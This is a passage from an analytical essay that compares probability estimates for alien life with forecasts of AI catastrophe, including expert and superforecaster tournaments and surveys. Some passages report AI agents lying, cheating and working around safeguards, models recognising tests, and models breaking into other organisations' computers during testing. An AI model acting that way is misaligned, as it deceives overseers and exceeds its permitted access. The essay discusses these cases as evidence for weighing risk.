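$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda a}}{1 - e^{-\lambda b}}$$

If *λ* is large, this is close to 1. If *λ* is tiny, life arises at most once and is equally likely to do so at any moment in the window, so the probability is *a*/*b*. The early start can therefore favour a high rate over a very low one by at most a factor of *b*/*a*. With Spiegel and Turner's optimistic figures, *a* is 0.2 billion years and *b* is 3 billion, so the factor is 15. With their conservative figures, it is only 1.1.

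A factor of 15 is small compared with the range of rates that scientists consider possible, so the conclusion depends mostly on the prior:

| Prior belief | Conclusion after the evidence |
|---|---|
| All rates from 0 to 1,000 are equally likely | The rate is almost certainly high |
| All average waiting times from a million to a trillion years are equally likely | The rate is almost certainly low |
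| Every power of ten from 0.001 to 1,000 is equally likely | There is a 12% chance that the rate is below 1 |

Under the first two priors, the evidence hardly changes the estimate. Spiegel and Turner found that a 2002 analysis, which had concluded that life is probably common, had implicitly used the first. They prefer the third, under which the evidence lowers the chance of a rate below 1 from 50% to 12%. But the prior's lower limit of 0.001 is arbitrary. If the prior extends down to a rate at which life arises about once in the observable universe, their formula gives a roughly 40% chance of a rate below 1.

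### Kipping's odds

The astronomer David Kipping tried to reduce the dependence on priors. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats the time that intelligence takes to evolve as a second unknown, and compares the hypothesis that life starts quickly on planets like Earth with the hypothesis that it starts slowly. To be cautious, he assumes whatever is least favourable to a quick start, which is that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. With most of the dates in question, the minimum odds are then

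$$\frac{T}{2t}$$

where *T* is the time for which Earth can support complex life, about 5.3 billion years, and *t* is the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. If life usually starts slowly, the chance of it starting within *t* is roughly *t*/*T*. The 2 corrects for the selection effect. When intelligence is slow too, the histories that leave enough time for it tend to be those in which life began early, and this doubles the chance of an early start.

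Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updates the calculation with new evidence. The first row comes from the 2020 paper and needs a slightly different formula:

| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Minimum odds for a quick start |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed microfossils in Australia | 3.5 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Fossil structures in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
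| Carbon in ancient crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Genetic dating of the last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

Statisticians often call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence, and only the last row passes that mark. That result holds up well when Kipping changes the other inputs. The odds would still be 10 to 1 even if an unknown civilisation had existed 535 million years ago. But he notes that the genetic date is new and may be wrong, and that planets with conditions like Earth's may be rare.

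These odds are also less decisive than they seem, because they multiply whatever odds a person starts with. Someone who began at even odds should now be 93% confident that life starts quickly, but a chemist who began at a thousand to one against should be only 1.3% confident. Kipping's method removes the need for a prior over rates but still requires one over the two hypotheses. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) says his work narrows the uncertainty without removing it, and Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start does not rule out life being rare. For intelligence, Kipping's odds are 3 to 2 that it is rare, which is almost no evidence.

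Brewer and colleagues give an example of how far one observation can mislead. A woman has spent her whole life in a cell and knows only that she was born in Monaco. If she initially treats every division of the world's population between countries as equally likely, she should become 75% confident that Monaco has more people than the United States. Her reasoning is correct, but her only data point is unusual.

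A second origin of life would be much better evidence, because observers could exist without finding one. Spiegel and Turner consider the discovery that life arose independently on Mars within half a billion years, assuming the same underlying rate as on Earth. At a rate of 0.001 per billion years, the chance of this would be 1 in 2,000. Together with the factor of 15 from Earth, the discovery would favour a high rate over that one by about 30,000 to 1. The factor would be larger against even lower rates, whereas Earth's early start can never contribute more than 15.

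### The case against a number for AI catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI well enough for governments to act on it. They examine three things a forecaster might use to convince a sceptic (past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts) and find each inadequate.

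Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class, or set of past cases, is ever uniquely correct, but the choice matters more for some estimates than for others. For car accidents, they suggest, it might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't use any of these to determine whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

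A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the risk by extrapolating from thousands of recorded small impacts, because asteroid strikes are purely physical. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and no one has a tested model of either.

The remaining way to judge an estimate is by the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers.

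This is too pessimistic. Their calculation gives the two forecasters different events, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 events would be enough, and if all the events had a probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. A forecasting site could collect that many. Their other objection is more serious. No one would believe a forecaster who announced that aliens will land within a year, even one with a brilliant record on elections. Similarly, skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to AI extinction. Choosing which past forecasts to judge someone by raises the reference class problem again.

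Some people who take the danger seriously concede much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), the informal name for the probability someone assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help across a wide range of possible risks, and they don't claim that the risk is zero. They oppose restricting AI development based on these estimates because they think a democracy should not limit people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. They also say that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers. But a foundation still wants an accurate estimate, and their reasons for doubting these estimates apply equally when a foundation uses them.

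### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A probability can be unreliable without being low. A reader made this point in a comment on the essay, noting that Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know that. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a related objection to their later work, rejecting the idea of putting some dangers in a separate category of "speculative risk" and giving that category low priority. A funder who does this is in practice treating the probability as close to zero, with no more evidence for zero than for 5%.

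*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stating probabilities as a way to hold forecasters accountable. If they give probabilities about AI progress, others can see who is repeatedly right. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are worth having, so the disagreement is mainly about whether accuracy in forecasting milestones is any evidence of accuracy in forecasting extinction.

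*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a position in between, that a single extinction probability can be informative if the forecaster specifies the period, the outcome, the evidence and the assumptions about how people will use AI. Otherwise two people with different numbers may be answering different questions. Assumptions about precautions are especially difficult, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that works. An estimate of *P* in the value-per-dollar formula may therefore already account for some of the safety work that belongs in *s*₀.

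Cotra (2026), who thinks the danger is serious, gives the most sympathetic reply. *Science and speculation* compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. Such rules make science trustworthy to people with different priors, but they also make it slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and by Cotra's reckoning scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. Cotra would still keep the strict standards for policy, because she thinks looser ones are more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI regulation.

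She worries that researchers will not have eighty years to study AI. She sees a serious chance that the conservative standards will get people killed in this case, because AI is changing faster than researchers can study it. Her example is a randomised trial by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, which found that AI tools from early 2025 slightly slowed programmers down. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, some participants dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on because they did not want to risk having to do their usual tasks without AI. METR reported in February 2026 that the trial's design no longer worked.

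Cotra nevertheless thinks scientists could reach enough agreement to support serious technical standards in time, partly because they still have so much to test. A private funder can therefore pay for tests as well as estimate the probability of catastrophe.

### Evidence that can still arrive

AI researchers can run new experiments on each new system, while astrobiologists may wait decades for a second example of life, if they ever get one. Ten or fifteen years ago, people argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised. Cotra points out that people have since done all three, and that there are thousands of publicly documented cases of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to complete a task.

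These cases show that such behaviour happens, but they are weaker evidence about extinction. Their weight there depends on how much more likely the misbehaviour is if AI is heading for a catastrophe than if it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing it is 90% if catastrophe is coming and 60% if it isn't, because companies might release unreliable agents either way. The evidence then multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises a credence of 5% to about 7%. Someone who thinks that controllable AI would hardly ever cheat should raise it much further, so people who agree on every observation can still disagree about the risk.

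Extrapolating from past harm doesn't give a reliable estimate either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers estimating the risk from deaths caused by AI, as analysts do with terrorism, where many small attacks give some guide to the frequency of large ones. But AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. With more data, the method would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current AI, not for the future systems that people worry about.

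Good behaviour in tests is also ambiguous because, as Casper and Mindermann report, some models show signs of recognising a test. Astronomers studying a planet's atmosphere don't have this problem, because the atmosphere doesn't react to being observed.

Astrobiologists do have to worry about false alarms. In 2021 a group led by James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, proposed the seven-step Confidence of Life Detection scale for grading possible signs of life. At the first step, scientists detect a possible sign. They then rule out contamination, show that life could produce the sign in that environment, and exclude all known non-biological sources. The last three steps require a second, independent sign, observations that rule out the remaining alternatives, and follow-up observations that confirm predictions about how the supposed organisms behave.

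AI researchers could grade a report of misbehaviour in much the same way. They would first check that the test was not faulty and that the instructions had not invited the behaviour, then see whether another team could reproduce the behaviour with a different method. The grade would show how confident to be that a particular system had tried to evade control, but not how probable a catastrophe is, just as the astrobiologists' scale does not measure how common life is.

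In the last of the three essays in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik propose that their field learn from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). They want researchers to agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests that would detect its arrival, and prepare international protocols for what to do next. SETI already has all of these for radio signals. They do not suggest grading evidence of catastrophe.

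The definition is the hardest part to copy. People searching for aliens can look for a narrow-band signal, which has no known natural source, but no single test result distinguishes AGI from a system that is merely good at tests. Begoli and Sadovnik note that a machine might do very well on an IQ test and still fail at much simpler tasks. They also accept that the analogy is limited, because contact with aliens could happen suddenly. People will probably build AGI gradually, so detecting it may take years.

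## What experts and forecasters say about AI catastrophe and alien life

When there are no past cases to count, researchers can ask people what they expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. The experts worked on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The superforecasters were generalists with a record of high accuracy on questions about events up to about two years away.

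### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October. Participants exchanged arguments online in teams and could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for disasters from any cause, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* covers the forecasts for AI alone. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

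| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. Individual estimates varied far more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

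People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This may be because some people are more easily alarmed than others. The dangers may also be connected, since AI could help someone design a disease.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. Some participants later blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, by which time the details had faded. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

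### Scoring the first forecasts

Answers are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores them. Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
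| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved quickly, so together they count for little more than one result, which would favour the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

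Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

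Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. The organisers therefore couldn't use it to judge whose long-range estimates to trust, as they had hoped to do. The track record so far gives no reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%.

More recent scoring of forecasts about AI progress gives a similar result. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to listen to the experts and company heads about when AI will gain new capabilities, but it doesn't show how dangerous those capabilities will be.

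### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the 11 concerned experts. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and many of them give existential risk a high priority. The two groups read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned expert spent 31.

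At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median concerned expert gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the organisers calculated that one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap.

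The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. Some evidence of this kind has since appeared. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. People had disabled some safeguards in those tests, so the incidents are weaker evidence than a break-in by a model with all its safeguards in place would be.

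Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned expert gave 88%. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress therefore can't explain most of the gap between the groups. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

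The two groups' estimates were closer for a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The term "sceptics" is a little misleading, since many of them thought even their own estimates for this century were worryingly high.

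The organisers traced much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts began from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. This is another example of the reference class problem, and the two sides still chose differently after months of argument. The concerned experts were also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps.

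A commenter on the study objected that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the argument for AI catastrophe had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. That is a reasonable point, but those records come from short-range questions, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress when they gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

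### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 expert panel how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
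|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The risk is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress in the later rows, and more than 12 times higher in the first. Without either assumption, the experts' estimates are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Both figures are consistent with about a one in four chance of rapid progress and slow progress otherwise, though the medians of a whole panel needn't combine this way, and progress could also fall in between. If forecasters have been underestimating AI progress, as Todd found, the chance of rapid progress should be set higher than one in four.

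In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects weekly forecasts from several leading AI models. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

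Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to unusual ones. The AI models' estimates broadly agree with the expert panel's, but this is weak confirmation because a model that searches the web for the risk of an AI catastrophe may well find the panel's own report.

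### Asking AI researchers

These projects involved dozens or hundreds of forecasters and experts. Surveys of AI researchers reach thousands, though most of those invited don't reply.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest large survey of AI researchers, carried out in the summer of 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey, gives 4%, which matches the share of those invited whose answers were used.

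The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or roughly equaled its risks.

The 5% median for extinction or something similar, from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, doesn't contradict these answers. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. But the two results leave different impressions, so quoting only one will mislead people.

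The AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. Its organisers offered participants $50 and kept the invitation vague, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. Nearly everyone who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which is the best evidence against a serious bias. The people who replied may still differ from the 85% who didn't, but this evidence makes it unlikely that a few very worried respondents produced the result.

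It's unclear how much the respondents knew about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn them.

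*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This result doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is, because a researcher could support that policy over job losses or cyberattacks while thinking extinction very unlikely.

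### Warnings with different deadlines

The most publicized estimates come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years. Many outlets covered his estimate, including Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, then warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano went further at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported.

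| Source | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful" |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High" |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 2% |

Hubinger and the panel disagree. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is the event the panel considered. Hubinger's estimate for that event must therefore be at least as high as his estimate for extinction, which makes it more than five times the panel's 2%. Someone could consistently accept both Christiano's "high risk" and the panel's 2%, however, because an AI could take control and leave most people alive.

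Lists of p(doom) figures hide these differences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compiles estimates from less than 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider existential catastrophe. It lists Christiano at 46%, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he gave 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying within those ten years.

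The wording of an estimate can also change as people repeat it. The Forecasting Research Institute introduces AIRO by writing that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction in the next few decades at 25%. Amodei gave 25% as the chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much milder than extinction.

Other researchers have given estimates without a time frame. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, believes there is about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high". A funder can't tell from these estimates how much of the risk falls in the next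 decade, which matters a lot when deciding whether the work can wait.

### What scientists believe about alien life

Astrobiologists also disagree about extraterrestrial life, which nobody has observed. *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, published by Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues in *Nature Astronomy* in 2025, reports the results of four surveys. In February 2024, the team emailed 1,176 astrobiologists to ask how far they agreed that extraterrestrial life of at least a basic kind is likely to exist somewhere in the universe, and 521 (about 44%) replied. The team also put the statement to 1,397 scientists in other fields, of whom 534 replied. Two later surveys asked astrobiologists about complex life and intelligent life.

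| Statement | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic life is likely to exist | Astrobiologists | 86.6% |
| Basic life is likely to exist | Other scientists | 88.4% |
| Complex life is likely to exist | Astrobiologists | 67.4% |
| Intelligent life is likely to exist | Astrobiologists | 58.2% |

Fewer than 2% of astrobiologists disagreed that basic life likely exists beyond Earth, and about 10% disagreed that intelligent life does. Most of those who didn't agree were neutral. Physicists and biologists gave similar answers about basic life, so Simpson and Mayr's opposition to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence doesn't seem to reflect general pessimism among biologists about life elsewhere.

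An anonymous reviewer objected that there is effectively no evidence for alien life, so even widespread agreement can't justify moderate confidence. Vickers and colleagues reply that indirect evidence counts too, which is right in principle, since the number of habitable planets is relevant. They asked four people at an astrobiology centre in Edinburgh to rate the evidence that alien life is likely to exist, and after about 20 minutes the four settled on 7 out of 10. This rating adds almost nothing, because it is another opinion from the same profession.

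The percentages are also easy to misread. The 86.6% figure is the share of respondents who agreed that alien life is likely, not the probability that it exists. If every astrobiologist thought there was a 60% chance of alien life, all of them could agree that it is "likely", and the survey would show 100% agreement.

### Selection, interests and wording

People who think alien life is likely may be more inclined to become astrobiologists. Vickers and colleagues tested for this by surveying other scientists, who were just as likely as astrobiologists to agree with the statement. But 2.4% of the other scientists strongly disagreed, compared with 0.4% of astrobiologists, so the field may put off a few firm sceptics. The team also defined astrobiologists broadly, including chemists who study the origin of life on Earth, which would make any selection effect harder to detect.

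For AI, by contrast, superforecasters (outsiders with good forecasting records) gave much lower estimates than the experts in the 2022 tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts probably included more people who had chosen their work because they were worried. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk is an extreme case of this kind of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members gave a median of about 50% before the event, on nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered with 5%. Selection can also lower estimates, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to help build it and so be missing from surveys of AI researchers.

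Astrobiologists gain if the public and Congress expect a discovery, and AI safety researchers gain if donors expect a disaster. AI companies' interests are less clear. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that the latest warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Claiming that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful but also invites regulation. One of the September warnings also came from an employee who was leaving. Interests like these are a reason to examine an argument more carefully, but they can't show whether it's wrong.

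Benthall also asks what outcome could be "similarly bad" to extinction. AI Impacts chose such wording to include events that would effectively end humanity without killing everyone, and concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction.

The format of a question can matter even more than its wording. In a public survey connected with the tournament, some people estimated the chance of extinction as a percentage. Others saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly a million times lower.

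If experts were affected even slightly in the same way, their medians would be much less informative. AI Impacts doubts that they were, because a researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. AI Impacts also knows of only one case where the effect has appeared, and nobody has shown that the lower numbers are more accurate. This is a fair defence of the 5%, but a weaker one of the superforecasters' 0.38%, because people have the least practice with probabilities that small. Repeating the experiment on experts would cost little compared with the decisions that depend on their answers.

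Nobody can fully check either kind of opinion against what happens. Finding a single alien microbe would prove that alien life exists, but no number of lifeless planets could prove that it doesn't. With AI extinction, people can only ever observe that it hasn't happened, because no one would be left to record it. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will count slightly against Hubinger's estimate.

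### From existence to detection

News reports often turn survey answers about whether alien life exists into predictions that someone will soon find it. In *Do aliens exist?*, Vickers quotes headlines with the phrases "only a matter of time" and "we are close", although the surveys had no questions about whether or when alien life would be discovered.

Alien life could be almost certain to exist and still be very unlikely to be found. If the observable universe has 10²⁰ habitable planets and life arises on one in 10¹⁸ of them, then about 100 planets have life, and it's almost certain that at least one does. But a telescope that inspects 100 habitable planets without error has only a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of finding life. Astrobiologists in this universe would be right to agree strongly that alien life is likely to exist while expecting the search to fail.

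Astrobiologists separate the two questions when asked directly. In 2025 researchers announced possible signs of life on the planet K2-18b and then in a rock on Mars. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, found that only 6.6% of astrobiologists agreed that scientists had probably found life on K2-18b, and 15.1% agreed about Mars.

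The team also converted these answers into average credences of 28% and 41%, which seem surprisingly high. About half of each figure comes from neutral answers, which the team counted as 50%, although some neutral respondents may have declined to guess. Without the neutral answers, the averages fall to about 20% and 35%. The conversion also counts "strongly disagree" as 5%, so the average would be 5% even if every respondent strongly disagreed with a claim.

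The AI estimates have the same limit, because nearly all of them concern whether the danger is real, not whether research will prevent a catastrophe. Someone could accept Irving's 50% and think that another $100 million of research would achieve a great deal, or nothing.

The panel's scenarios come closest to an estimate of what an intervention could achieve. The experts' figure for 2050 is four percentage points, or four-fifths, lower if progress is slow, but deliberately slowing AI down might have a different effect. Progress might be slow because the technology had reached its limits, and a world in which governments had forced companies to slow down could be quite different. To estimate the effect of a policy or research programme, the institute would have to ask about it specifically.

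The panel's forecasts also include guesses about how people will respond. Some members gave low estimates because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

### Whether to exchange numbers at all

Harford doubts that trading p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more rigorous by having people define an event, set a deadline and wait, but waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event would kill everyone. Harford also suspects that many predictions are small talk or attempts to get attention. Geoffrey Hinton called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable", but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

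Even an accurate estimate might not help funders much. Harford recalls a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a funder who correctly estimated the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% still wouldn't know whether to pay for better safety tests, work on a treaty, or protection against engineered diseases.

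Supporters of the surveys reply that people guess about the future whether or not they write the guess down. AI Impacts adds that its surveys disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, but accepts that the exact figures are rough. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger argues that policy disagreements are much harder to discuss without a set of reference probabilities.

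People can also act without a probability estimate of their own. Gowers had worried more about climate change than about AI, and joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute because he didn't know how worried to be. That is enough reason to spend time on a question, but a foundation dividing a budget between AI safety and something else will eventually have to assume a probability, and others can challenge it only if the foundation states it.

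Forecasts of smaller disasters avoid part of Harford's objection, because people will be around to score them. The expert panel's median forecast is a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Members of the public gave 35%. Superforecasters gave 70%, although in 2022 they had been much less worried than experts about extinction. If a disaster of this size happens, experts and superforecasters both think there is an even chance that it will happen by 2035.
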